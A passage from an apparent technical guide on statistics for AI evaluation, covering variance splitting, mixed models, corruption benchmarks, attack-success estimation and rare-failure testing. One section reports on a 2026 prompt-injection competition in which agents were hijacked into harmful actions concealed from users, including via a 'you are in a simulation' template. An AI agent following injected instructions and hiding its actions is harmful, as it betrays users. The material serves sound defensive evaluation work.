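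If the evaluators care only about these 40 tasks, the difficulty of the tasks is not a matter of chance. Only the variation between attempts counts, and the standard error is

√(0.08/200) = 0.020, or 2.0 percentage points.

If they want to know about similar tasks, they must add the variation between tasks, of which they have sampled only 40:

√(0.08/40 + 0.08/200) ≈ 0.049, or 4.9 points.

Evaluators who treat all 200 results as independent get

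√(0.16/200) ≈ 0.028, or 2.8 points,

which is wrong for both questions. The corresponding 95% interval runs from 14.5% to 25.5%. The correct one is 16.1% to 23.9% for these tasks and 10.4% to 29.6% for similar ones.

Evaluators can get the 4.9 points by averaging the five attempts at each task and calculating the standard error from the 40 averages, without splitting the variance.

NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, points out that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A developer could then truthfully report that one model is better on the benchmark, even though a buyer would have no good evidence that it is better on similar tasks.

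### How many attempts per item

For generalized accuracy, further attempts at the same 40 tasks soon stop helping.

| Design | Results | Standard error for similar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 40 tasks, 5 attempts each | 200 | 4.9 points |
| 40 tasks, 10 attempts each | 400 | 4.7 points |
| 40 tasks, unlimited attempts | – | 4.5 points |
| 80 tasks, 5 attempts each | 400 | 3.5 points |
| 200 tasks, 1 attempt each | 200 | 2.8 points |

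The last row has the same number of results as the first, but they are spread over 200 tasks. These results are independent, so the simple formula is correct.

Repeats are still worthwhile if new tasks are expensive. For a fixed budget, the number of attempts per task that gives the smallest standard error is

K = √[(cost of a task/cost of an attempt) × (variance within tasks/variance between tasks)].

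The two variances are equal in the invented test, so five attempts per task is best if writing and checking a new task costs 25 times as much as one attempt. If a new task costs no more than an attempt, one attempt per task is best. Evaluators who use an existing benchmark should normally run every task once before running any task twice.

Evaluators can't measure an agent's consistency on a task with a single attempt. Five attempts per task are enough to estimate an average over many tasks, but they provide little information about any one task. If an agent succeeds half the time on a task, the standard error of its success rate from five attempts is 22 percentage points.

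### The mixed model

Instead of averaging, Keller and colleagues recommend a *generalized linear mixed model*, a method that other sciences have long used but evaluators of AI rarely do. A simple one for a robustness test has two lines:

Y ~ Bernoulli(p)

ln(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x + uᵢ, with uᵢ ~ N(0, τ²).

Y is the result of one attempt, 1 for success and 0 for failure, and p is the probability of success. The first line means that each attempt is like a coin toss that lands on "success" with probability p. The left side of the second line is the logit of p, the conversion that Taori and colleagues used for accuracies. The logit can take any value, so p stays between 0 and 1 whatever the sum on the right is.

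β₀ is the logit for an item of typical difficulty under normal conditions. The variable x is 0 under normal conditions and 1 under the perturbation, which makes β₁ the effect of the perturbation. A negative β₁ means that it lowers the chance of success. These two are *fixed effects*, the same for every item. The *random effect* uᵢ is how much easier than typical item i is. The model treats the items' uᵢ as draws from a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of τ, and the tested items as a sample from it. That is what allows evaluators to draw conclusions about items they haven't tested.

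The model fitted to the 40-task agent's results has β₀ = −2.9 and τ = 3. The agent's probability of success is only 5% on a typical task but averages 20% over all tasks, because the easy ones pull the average up. Generalized accuracy is this 20% average, so evaluators have to average the probabilities over all values of uᵢ and can't just convert β₀ to a probability. If rewording the tasks has an effect of β₁ = −1, the probability of success falls by 3 points on a typical task (from 5% to 2%) but by 23 points on a task with uᵢ = 3 (from 52% to 29%).

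This model assumes that rewording shifts every item's logit equally. If rewording affects some items more than others, evaluators can add a term vᵢx, where vᵢ is the additional effect on item i. In a robustness test, a large spread in vᵢ matters as much as β₁, because a perturbation with a small average effect may still severely reduce performance on a few items. To estimate the spread well, evaluators need several attempts per item under both conditions.

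AI 800-3 also uses such models to split the variance into differences between questions and differences between repeated runs of the same question. The tested language models averaged about 83% on two tasks from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, one with word problems about simple tables and one that asks whether an argument is logically valid. Repeated runs of the same question gave more consistent results on the tables task than on the logic task, but the tables questions differed more from one another. An evaluator with money for more runs should therefore add questions to the tables task, while repeats help relatively more on the logic task.

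According to NIST, a well-specified mixed model gives much the same estimates of generalized accuracy as plain averages. Its intervals are narrower, but they depend on additional assumptions, such as that uᵢ is normally distributed. Evaluators should check the assumptions that can be tested against the data, because a badly chosen model can also produce narrow intervals.

### Items that share a source

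Attempts at the same task are one kind of *clustered* results, which resemble each other more than results picked at random. Questions about the same text or photographs from the same morning are others. If each source contributes m results and a share ρ of the variance lies between sources, the variance of the average grows by the *design effect*

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

For the 40-task agent this is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, and multiplying the wrong standard error of 2.8 points by √3 gives the correct 4.9 points.

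Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, used GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems that software generates from templates by changing details, to measure how much scores vary when the problems come from fewer templates. When Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems from 100 different templates, a small language model's scores had a standard deviation of 2.65 points. The standard deviation rose to 9.24 points when each draw had ten problems from each of ten templates. Intervals that treated the problems as independent were equally wide in both cases, and the share that contained the score for the whole pool fell from 99% to 51%.

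The effect was smaller on SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks come from 12 software projects, because the projects differ less from one another than the templates do. Even so, 40 tasks from two projects gave only as much information as about 26 tasks picked at random.

Evaluators can allow for clusters by repeatedly resampling whole sources from their results and measuring how much the score varies. This works poorly with few sources. In Qiu's tests, nominal 95% intervals from this method contained the target 85% of the time with ten templates, 53% with two software projects and never with one, since a single project can't show how projects differ. Qiu got better intervals by estimating ρ from a separate pilot or from earlier models' published results. With that correction, coverage on single-attempt success rates returned to 93–98%. For success within 16 attempts, it reached only 76% with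 ten templates, so the correction needs checking before it is used for attacks that count as successful if any of several attempts works.

The carmaker has this problem if it took its fog photographs on a few mornings, because all signs from one morning share the same fog. Suppose it photographed about 89 signs on each of 12 mornings, and differences between mornings account for 1% of the variance in the drop. The design effect is 1 + 88 × 0.01 = 1.88, which raises the standard error of the drop from 0.80 to 1.10 points. The upper limit for a measured drop of 3.0 points then rises from 4.3 to 4.8, just below the threshold of 5. Military testers have the same problem when their trials last only a few days. Mobility Engineering Technology's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* describes a mixed model for them that gives each day its own random deviation, so that they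 can generalise beyond the days they tested.

### The dispute over small samples

Miller's standard errors, like the carmaker's intervals, rely on the *central limit theorem*, which says that the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal distribution. Evaluators don't have to assume anything about how difficulty is distributed among the tasks. When tasks are clustered, Miller adds a term for how strongly results within a cluster are correlated. The method requires many independent tasks, or many clusters if tasks are clustered.

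Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against using the central limit theorem's normal approximation for specialised benchmarks, which often have only tens or hundreds of tasks. They simulated tests with 3 to 100 items and a known true accuracy. With 100 items, nominal 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer items they contained it even less often.

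The trouble is easy to see when a model answers 19 of 20 questions correctly. The usual formula gives an interval from 85.4% to 104.6%, which is impossible at the upper end and too optimistic at the lower. Bowyer and colleagues recommend two alternatives. One is the *Wilson interval*,

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)]/(1 + z²/n),

where p̂ is the measured share, n the number of items and z is 1.96 for 95%. It runs from 76.4% to 99.1%. The other is *Bayesian*: evaluators start from a *prior*, a distribution that expresses what they consider plausible before the test, and update it with the results. If they consider every accuracy equally likely at first, 19 successes and one failure give an interval from 76.2% to 98.8%.

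For the carmaker's first test, with 910 correct readings out of 1,000, the Wilson interval runs from 89.1% to 92.6%, compared with 89.2% to 92.8% under the normal approximation. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the normal approximation works with thousands of items, but they argue that evaluators can rarely tell in advance whether a sample is large enough, and that the alternatives are just as easy to use.

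Their case is strongest for single accuracies with independent items. For clustered questions, only a Bayesian model of the clusters had the right coverage at all sample sizes, but the simulated data came from the same model and prior that the Bayesian method assumed, which real questions may not match. When they repeated the simulations with data that didn't match the prior, the Bayesian intervals generally covered the true value at least as often as the normal ones.

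*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, goes further and models all levels at once, from attempts through tasks and domains to language models. It is designed for tests with fewer than 20 data points as well as larger ones. It compensates for scarce data with *partial pooling*, which moves each group's estimate towards the average of the others, and furthest where data are scarce. If the invented agent succeeded in all five attempts at one of its 40 tasks, partial pooling would put its success rate on that task at about 87% instead of 100%.

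Evaluators who use the framework have to choose priors and assume that the groups are similar enough for data from one to improve the estimates for another. The second assumption is risky in a robustness assessment. If the carmaker had only ten photographs taken through a wet lens and the classifier misread half of them, pooling them with thousands of easier photographs would make the wet lens look less harmful than it is. The assessment is meant to find such exceptions, so the carmaker should also report the unpooled result and collect more wet-lens photographs.

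Luettgau and colleagues also list as an advantage that evaluators can infer two models are equivalent if their intervals fully overlap. But small samples give wide intervals, which often overlap even when the models differ a lot. To judge equivalence, evaluators need to fix a margin beforehand, as in the carmaker's fog test.

Kuhn and Couch (2025), in *Measuring LLM Effectiveness*, make a different criticism of Miller's approach. They consider it correct but "very myopic", because ordinary mixed models already solve nearly all such problems. They put 25 programming questions to three language models, three times each, and graded the answers as incorrect, partially correct or correct. In a mixed model with a random effect for each question, the odds of a better grade were 1.73 times as high for Claude 4 Sonnet as for GPT-4.1, with a 95% interval from 0.92 to 3.26. A Bayesian version of the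 same model gave nearly the same interval and a 92.1% probability that Claude was better. The Bayesian result is easier to explain to a buyer, but both intervals include 1, which would mean no difference. Kuhn and Couch would need more questions to make either interval much narrower.

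## Combining results across conditions and attempts

An assessment can produce dozens of results, but decision-makers usually want one number. Every way of combining the results loses information, so evaluators should choose a summary that suits the decision and name it in the protocol.

Suppose the invented carmaker has to choose between its retrained classifier and a supplier's. It has tested both in five conditions and used recordings from its test cars to estimate how often cars pass signs in each condition. These figures are also invented.

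| Condition | Share of signs passed | Retrained classifier misreads | Supplier's classifier misreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 70% | 5% | 6% |
| Rain | 20% | 6% | 7% |
| Fog | 5% | 8% | 9% |
| Low sun | 4% | 10% | 10% |
| Fog with a wet lens | 1% | 41% | 20% |

Which classifier is better depends on the summary.

| Summary | Retrained | Supplier's | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
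| Plain mean | 14.0% | 10.4% | Comparing models when nobody knows how often each condition occurs |
| Mean weighted by exposure | 5.9% | 6.7% | Estimating the total number of misreadings on the road |
| Worst condition | 41% | 20% | Approving a system that has to be safe in every condition |
| 95% quantile (the rate not exceeded for 95% of signs) | 8% | 9% | Promising a level of performance with a stated share of exceptions |
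| Full profile | all five rates | all five rates | Finding out what to fix, or letting others apply their own rule |

The plain mean depends on how the evaluators divide up the conditions. If they split rain into light and heavy rain, rain would count twice. Weighting by exposure avoids this, but the carmaker has to estimate each condition's share of signs passed correctly. If fog with a wet lens made up more than about 4.4% of signs passed, and clear weather correspondingly less, the supplier's classifier would have the lower weighted mean.

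Rare conditions hardly affect a weighted mean, so fog with a wet lens adds only 0.4 percentage points to the retrained classifier's total. The 95% quantile would still be 8% even if the classifier misread every sign in fog with a wet lens. If a single misreading can cause a serious accident, or an attacker can choose the condition, the carmaker should look at the worst condition.

Even a worst-condition figure usually contains averages. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) tests how eight kinds of sensor fault affect models that forecast quantities such as a wind turbine's power. For each fault, it averages the results over severities from harmless to the strongest tested, then reports the worst of the eight averages. A model that copes with slight sensor drift but fails under strong drift can therefore get a middling result for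 drift. The severities are standard settings, and users who want to assess their own system have to adjust them to the faults recorded there.

### The mean corruption error

Some conditions are harder than others for every model, and researchers sometimes adjust for this before they average. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet photographs to which they applied 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, snow and artificial fog, at five severities each. This gives 75 error rates per model. To combine them, they divide by the errors of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The *corruption error* for corruption c is

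CE(c) = [E(1,c) + … + E(5,c)]/[A(1,c) + … + A(5,c)],

where E(s,c) is the model's error rate at severity s and A(s,c) is AlexNet's. The *mean corruption error*, or mCE, is the average of the 15 corruption errors, expressed as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition. ResNet-50, a later design, scored 76.7.

Dividing by AlexNet's error rate gives the corruptions different weights. Averaged over the five severities, AlexNet misclassified 56.5% of images with altered brightness and 92.3% of images with impulse noise (scattered wrong pixels). One more percentage point of error therefore raises a model's corruption error by 1/0.565 ≈ 1.77 points for brightness, but only by 1/0.923 ≈ 1.08 points for impulse noise. A mistake on an image with altered brightness counts about 1.6 times as much as one on an image with impulse noise, only because AlexNet made fewer mistakes on the former.

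Dividing by AlexNet's errors can reverse a ranking. Suppose two invented models differ only on brightness and impulse noise. The first has error rates of 30% and 70%, and the second has 35% and 64%. The second has a slightly lower mean error, 49.5% against 50%. After division by AlexNet's errors, the first has the lower mean, 64.5 against 65.6. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that "any baseline will do", even one that is always wrong. That is true for setting a common scale, but the choice of baseline can decide which model ranks higher.

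Researchers have used the name mean corruption error (mCE) for scores calculated with different baselines. *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random Lp-norm Corruptions* (2023) uses a baseline error of 100%, which makes the mCE the plain mean error over 19 corruptions. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026) also averages over 19 corruptions but divides by the errors of a ResNet18. Readers can't compare either set of figures with those based on AlexNet.

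Hendrycks and Dietterich also define a *relative mCE*, which subtracts each model's error on clean images before dividing. ResNet-50 scored 105.0, so by this measure it lost slightly more accuracy to corruption than AlexNet did, although it made fewer errors on corrupted images. Relative mCE weights the corruptions even more unevenly. AlexNet's error rose by 13.0 points under brightness changes and 48.8 under impulse noise, so an extra point of error on brightness counts almost four times as much as one on impulse noise.

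Researchers still report the mCE, but ImageNet-C is now a weaker test of unfamiliar conditions. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, point out that developers now train image models on huge web collections that already contain blur, noise and compression faults. A model may therefore score well only because it saw such images in training. To address this, Li and colleagues designed six highly artificial distortions, such as rebuilding a picture from smaller pictures used as tiles. The accuracies of nine web-trained models had a standard deviation of about 27 points on the new set, compared with about 10 on other common sets, so the new set separates the models better.

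The criticism matters most to developers who claim that a model can handle unforeseen changes. A carmaker that wants to know how well a classifier handles blur has no reason to object if the classifier was trained on blurred images, as long as the test images are new.

### Few runs with scattered results

Averages are unreliable when evaluators have only a few, widely scattered results. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. Training takes so much computation that researchers commonly repeat it only three to ten times per task.

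Researchers who test programs on video games rescale the scores so that random play gets 0 and an average human player gets 1. Two programs scored above 50 on one game based on James Bond, which alone added more than 0.9 to their mean over 55 games. The median avoids such distortions but is too insensitive, since a program can score zero on nearly half of the games without changing it. The median is also imprecise, and Agarwal and colleagues found that researchers would need 50 to 100 runs on a benchmark of 26 games to deal with the uncertainty.

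They recommend the *interquartile mean*. Evaluators sort the results of all runs on all tasks, discard the lowest and the highest quarter, and average the rest. Take the invented scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6, 0.7, 1.2, 1.3 and 11.6. The mean is 2.0, although only one score is that high. The median is 0.65, and the interquartile mean is

(0.3 + 0.6 + 0.7 + 1.2)/4 = 0.7.

The interquartile mean uses half of the results, so it varies less from one set of runs to the next than the median does.

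The interquartile mean is sensible for comparing training methods but dangerous for deciding whether to approve a system. Suppose the carmaker trains its classifier with five seeds and tests each version in the five conditions. The interquartile mean discards the six lowest of the 25 accuracies. If the five results for fog with a wet lens are the lowest, the mean leaves out that condition entirely.

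Another of Agarwal and colleagues' measures, the *optimality gap*, is more useful for approval. It is the average amount by which results fall short of a target, with no credit for exceeding it. If the target is 90% accuracy in every condition, the retrained classifier falls short only in fog with a wet lens, by 31 points, so its average gap over the five conditions is 6.2 points. The supplier's classifier falls short by 10 points there, and its average gap is 2.0 points.

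A *performance profile* keeps all the results. For M tasks with N runs each, it plots

F(τ) = (number of results above τ)/(M × N)

for every possible threshold τ. Readers can then look up the share of results above whichever threshold they care about. If one model's curve lies above another's throughout, it is better at every threshold. Usually the curves cross, as they would for the carmaker's two classifiers. The retrained one has an error rate of at most 5% for 70% of signs passed, and the supplier's for none. At a limit of 20%, the supplier's classifier qualifies for all signs and the retrained one for 99%.

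Agarwal and colleagues show the uncertainty in the summary with a *stratified bootstrap*. They draw runs at random from those recorded for each task, with repeats allowed, recalculate the summary, and do this many times. The middle 95% of the recalculated values form the interval. Its width was about right with ten runs per task but too narrow with three. Because the tasks stay the same, the interval doesn't include the uncertainty about results on other, similar tasks.

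### The worst observed condition looks worse than it is

Evaluators who report the worst condition tend to overstate how bad it is. Suppose the carmaker tests 15 conditions on 200 signs each, and the classifier's true failure rate is 10% in every one. The observed rates scatter around 10% with a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9/200) ≈ 2.12 points, and the evaluators pick the highest. The highest of 15 independent values from a normal distribution lies on average 1.74 standard deviations above the middle. The highest observed rate therefore averages about

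10% + 1.74 × 2.12 points ≈ 13.7%,

or 13.8% without the normal approximation. No condition is actually that bad.

With 50 signs per condition the figure would be 17.4%, and with 1,000 signs it would be 11.6%. It also grows with the number of conditions, to 14.8% for 50 conditions of 200 signs each. An evaluator who divides the domain more finely will therefore report a worse result for the same classifier. Comparing the worst conditions of two classifiers is fair only if both were tested in the same conditions and on the same number of items.

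The same problem arises when researchers measure whether a model treats groups of people differently. According to *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022), common summaries of the differences between groups exaggerate them, so developers may try to correct a disparity that is negligible or doesn't exist. If the summary is the variance between groups, a simple correction is to subtract the average squared standard error and replace any negative result with zero. Slides in *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) trace this correction to 1954. If the carmaker's observed failure rates had a standard deviation of 3 points across conditions, their variance would be 9. Chance would account for 2.12² ≈ 4.5 of this, leaving a true standard deviation of about 2.1 points.

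Evaluators can test the worst condition again on new items and report only the new result. In the example, this result would average 10%, the correct value. Pooling both results would give about 11.8% on average, because evaluators selected the first one for being high.

When the conditions' true failure rates differ, the condition with the highest observed rate may not be the worst, so it is safer to re-test the highest three or four and report a new result for each. If new items are unavailable, evaluators can split the existing ones at random, using one half to find the worst condition and the other to estimate its failure rate, though this makes the standard error larger. Neither method helps with untested conditions, and one of those may be worse than any in the report.

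### Success within k attempts

An attacker who fails once can try again, so evaluators often report the share of tasks on which at least one of k attempts succeeds. Let pᵢ be the probability that a single attempt at task i succeeds. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ. For T tasks, the expected share with at least one success is

S(k) = (1/T) Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ].

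If every task has a 10% chance of success per attempt, the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%. If half of the tasks have no chance and the other half have 20%, the average for a single attempt is still 10%, but the average for ten attempts is only 0.5 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰) ≈ 45%, because more attempts don't help with the impossible tasks. For a given single-attempt average, S(k), the average chance of at least one success in k attempts, is highest when all tasks are equally hard. Evaluators who put the average success rate into the formula for equal tasks will therefore overestimate S(k) when difficulty varies.

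*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) describes the differences between tasks with a *Beta distribution*, a flexible curve for probabilities between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two parameters, α and β. For large k, the share of tasks on which every attempt fails is then roughly

[Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × k^(−α),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. With α = 0.5, an attacker has to make four times as many attempts to halve this share. The table compares three invented sets of tasks.

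| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% on every task | 10% | 65% | almost 100% |
| 0% on half the tasks, 20% on the rest | 10% | 45% | 50% |
| Beta distribution with α = 0.5, β = 4.5 | 10% | 45% | 80% |

The last two rows match for one attempt and for ten, but differ by 30 points for 100. Evaluators who have made only ten attempts per task can't tell whether the tasks where every attempt failed are impossible or just difficult, so any forecast for 100 attempts depends on what they assume about those tasks.

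The table also assumes that the attacker keeps trying the same task. A thief who will take any company's data can switch to another company after each failure. If the attacker picks a task at random for each attempt, each attempt has a 10% chance of success, and at least one of ten attempts succeeds 65% of the time in all three sets.

If evaluators have recorded n attempts at a task, of which c succeeded, they can estimate the success rate within k ≤ n attempts without bias as

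1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. With 2 successes in 20 attempts, the estimate for ten attempts is 76%. Putting the observed 10% into 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ gives 65%, which is too low on average.

All these formulas assume that the attacker learns nothing from one attempt that helps with the next. If somebody shows the carmaker's classifier the same photograph ten times, the answers are identical, so ten attempts are no more likely to succeed than one and the formulas overstate the risk. Adaptive attackers learn from each failure and reuse on one task what worked on another. Their later attempts are more likely to succeed, so the formulas understate the risk. The agent-hijacking experiments described earlier measured only the effect of repeating attacks, and an attacker who revised the attack after each failure might have done better.

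### The red-teaming competition published in March 2026

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which attackers were free to learn in this way. The security company Gray Swan ran it with several AI developers and the UK and US government institutes for AI security. Over three weeks, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 models in 41 scenarios, such as sorting email or repairing software. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its final answer.

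The participants succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against every model. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison between models covers 37 scenarios and leaves out four pilot scenarios.

These rates divide successes by all attempts. Participants could try an attack, look at the agent's response and submit the attack for judging only if it seemed to have worked. They submitted 67,634 attempts, so the overall success rate is 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions. Success can also be counted by scenario. Participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios (35%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

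The two figures for Claude Opus 4.5 also show that some scenarios were much harder than others, that participants made few attempts at some of them, or both. Participants attacked the model about 12,000 times, an average of 324 attempts per scenario. If each attempt had had the same independent 0.5% chance of success, they would have broken the model in about 80% of the scenarios, but they broke it in only 35%.

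Participants chose which model and scenario to attack, and their choices affect the attack success rates. Suppose attacks on two equally vulnerable models succeed 10% of the time in an easy scenario and 1% of the time in a hard one. If participants make 80% of their attempts on the first model in the easy scenario, its overall rate is 8.2%. If they make only 20% of their attempts on the second model in the easy scenario, its overall rate is 2.8%. Organisers can avoid this by assigning participants to targets at random, or by calculating a rate for each scenario and averaging these with the same weights for every model.

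As precautions, Gray Swan hid the models' names and made the default choice of model effectively random. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and Dziemian and colleagues found no clear relation between the number of attackers and the success rate. But the number of attackers is a poor measure of their skill, and the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. The paper gives a 95% interval of 4.68% to 4.96% for agents that use software tools. An interval that narrow would be justified only if the attempts were largely independent, which is doubtful when so few people made most of them. The organisers removed exact duplicates but still counted slightly reworded attacks separately. One template, in which the attacker told the agent that it was in a simulation, accounted for 63 of the attacks in a later selection and worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

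Dziemian and colleagues reran that selection, a fixed set of 2,679 successful attacks, on all 13 models, which gives a second comparison that doesn't depend on the participants' choice of target. Claude Opus 4.5 was still the most robust, with an attack success rate of 2.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 45%, was no longer the most vulnerable, since Qwen3 VL 235B reached 53%. This set has its own bias, because 344 attacks came from successes against Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 44 from successes against Claude Opus 4.5. Still, a buyer can have some confidence in Claude Opus 4.5's lead, since it appears in both comparisons. The difference in the competition between Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 1.0% and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 1.3% is much less certain.

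CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends such contests for finding out what dedicated attackers can do, particularly against models that withstand known attacks. They are less suited to estimating how often attacks succeed in practice. Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. This is reasonable with respect to the attackers' information, but the rates average over beginners and experts, and an expert with the same information would do better than the average.

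In *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, Dziemian (2026) warns that even a 0.5% attack success rate is a serious risk for agents that process thousands of external inputs a day. But the rate applies only to inputs that contain an attack. If an agent reads 5,000 inputs a day and one in 1,000 is an attack, a 0.5% success rate means one successful attack every 40 days on average. This calculation fails once an attacker reuses an injection that worked. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again.

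## Estimating rare failures

Some failures are harmful enough that evaluators need to know how often they occur, even though they may be too rare to appear in an ordinary test. Suppose the invented carmaker wants to know how often its classifier reads a 30 sign as 80. It tests 3,000 different 30 signs in clear weather, and the mistake never happens. The measured rate and the standard error from the usual formula are both zero, even though the test hasn't proved the mistake impossible.

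### What a test without failures shows

If the true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 3,000 trials this gives 0.0998%. The *rule of three* approximates the bound as 3/n, because ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3. Here it gives 0.1%. If the carmaker's cars pass 30 signs a million times, a rate of 0.1% would mean about 1,000 dangerous misreadings. The true rate may be far lower, but 3,000 trials are too few to establish that. To lower the bound to one in a million, the carmaker would need to test about 3 million signs without a failure.

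A good model can easily fail such a test. Suppose the carmaker requires a failure rate below 0.1% and the classifier's true rate is 0.02%. The classifier gets through 3,000 signs without a failure only 55% of the time. If the carmaker allows one failure, the bound becomes about 4.74/n. The test then needs 4,744 signs instead of 3,000, but the same classifier passes 75% of the time. The carmaker has to fix the number of permitted failures in the protocol and can't extend the test after seeing a failure.

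Repeated frames of the same sign don't count as separate trials here either. With 300 signs and ten frames of each, the bound could be as high as 1%.

### When use differs from the test

The bound applies only to signs from the same source as the tested ones. Suppose the carmaker took all its photographs by day, but cars pass 10% of signs at night, when the classifier misreads 2% of "30" signs as "80". The night signs alone would produce a failure rate of 0.2% in use, twice the upper bound, which was calculated correctly but only for daytime driving.

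Evaluators can allow for a change in proportions if they know how large it can be. If no kind of input is more than three times as common in use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most three times the rate under test conditions, so the bound rises from 0.1% to 0.3%. This adjustment doesn't help with night driving, which the test left out.

### Multilevel splitting

Few evaluators can photograph 3 million signs, but a computer can generate any number of perturbed versions of one photograph. The evaluators then estimate the violation probability under a distribution they specify, such as random noise of limited size. When failures are very rare, plain sampling still needs too many samples to be practical. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) uses *multilevel splitting*, which estimates the probability of a rare event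 through a sequence of less rare ones.

The method needs a score that measures how close the model is to failing. For a classifier, this can be its score for the most likely wrong answer minus its score for the right one, so that a value of zero or more counts as a failure. The evaluators then proceed as follows:

1. They draw N noisy versions of the photograph and compute the score of each.
2. They set a first level at the score that the highest 10% reach.
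3. They discard the other 90% and copy the survivors at random until they have N samples again.
4. They move each copy by many small random steps and reject any step that takes its score below the level. A further acceptance rule keeps the samples in the proportions that the original distribution has above that level.
5. They set the next level at the score that the highest 10% now reach, and repeat until the level arrives at zero.

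The violation probability is the product of the shares that passed each level. If the model can't fail, the procedure would never end, so Webb and colleagues stop it when the product falls below a preset minimum and report zero.

An idealised case shows the gain. Take a failure with a probability of one in a million, six levels that a tenth of the samples pass each time, and 1,000 independent samples per level. The variance of each estimated share, relative to the square of the share, is

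(1 − 0.1)/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.009.

The six relative variances add up to 0.054, so the relative error of the product is √0.054 ≈ 23%. With plain sampling the relative variance is about 1/(np), and evaluators need

n ≈ 1/(0.000001 × 0.054) ≈ 18.5 million

samples for the same precision.

The six levels use only 6,000 samples, but moving the copies between levels takes additional runs of the model. With 1,000 steps per copy, a setting that Webb and colleagues used, the five moves take about 5 million runs. Plain sampling would need less than four times as many, but this ratio grows quickly as failures become rarer. For a probability of one in a trillion, twelve levels take about 11 million runs and have a relative error of 33%. Plain sampling would need more than 9 trillion runs for the same error.

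Webb and colleagues checked splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already determined which of 500 properties of this network could be violated, and 172 could. Splitting found violating inputs for all 172. Plain sampling missed 8, although it used 10 billion samples and took about three minutes per property, compared with three seconds for splitting. Neither method reported a violation where none existed. On an image classifier with about two million parameters, the two methods agreed wherever failures were common enough for plain sampling to work.

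They also tracked a handwritten-digit classifier as it was trained to resist pixel changes of up to 0.1, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Its violation probability fell for changes of up to 0.2, but for changes of up to 0.3 it began to rise after about 20 passes through the training data. An evaluator who tested only changes of up to 0.1 would have missed this rise.

In practice, the samples are not independent, because copies of the same survivor resemble each other until they have moved far enough. Splitting also needs a score that rises gradually as samples approach failure. If the classifier misclassifies a sign only under one unusual pattern, and similar patterns do not raise the score, the score cannot guide samples toward the failure and the estimate will be too low.

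### Testing against a critical probability

A carmaker that only has to approve or reject a classifier doesn't need to know its exact probability of failure. *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) tests whether that probability is below a *critical probability* that the user sets in advance.

One version of splitting can work with as few as two samples. Each round discards the sample with the lower score and replaces it with a copy of the other, then moves the copy by random steps that keep its score above the discarded one. With two samples, it takes an average of 46 rounds to reach a score that only one input in 10¹⁰ exceeds. If the critical probability is 10⁻¹⁰ and the user accepts a 1% risk of a false pass, the test runs for 64 rounds to leave a margin. The model passes if the lower of the two scores is still below zero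 at the end. A critical probability of 10⁻³⁰ requires only 167 rounds, because the number of rounds grows roughly with the logarithm of the inverse of the critical probability.

Tit and colleagues tried this on ResNet-50 and 100 ImageNet photographs it classified correctly. With a critical probability of 10⁻¹⁵ and random pixel changes of up to 0.02, the model passed on 81% of the photographs, after about 1,500 runs each. A zero-failure test would need about 3 × 10¹⁵ runs per photograph to show the same with 95% confidence. *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* describes a later method that also uses the model's gradients to make such estimates more efficient.

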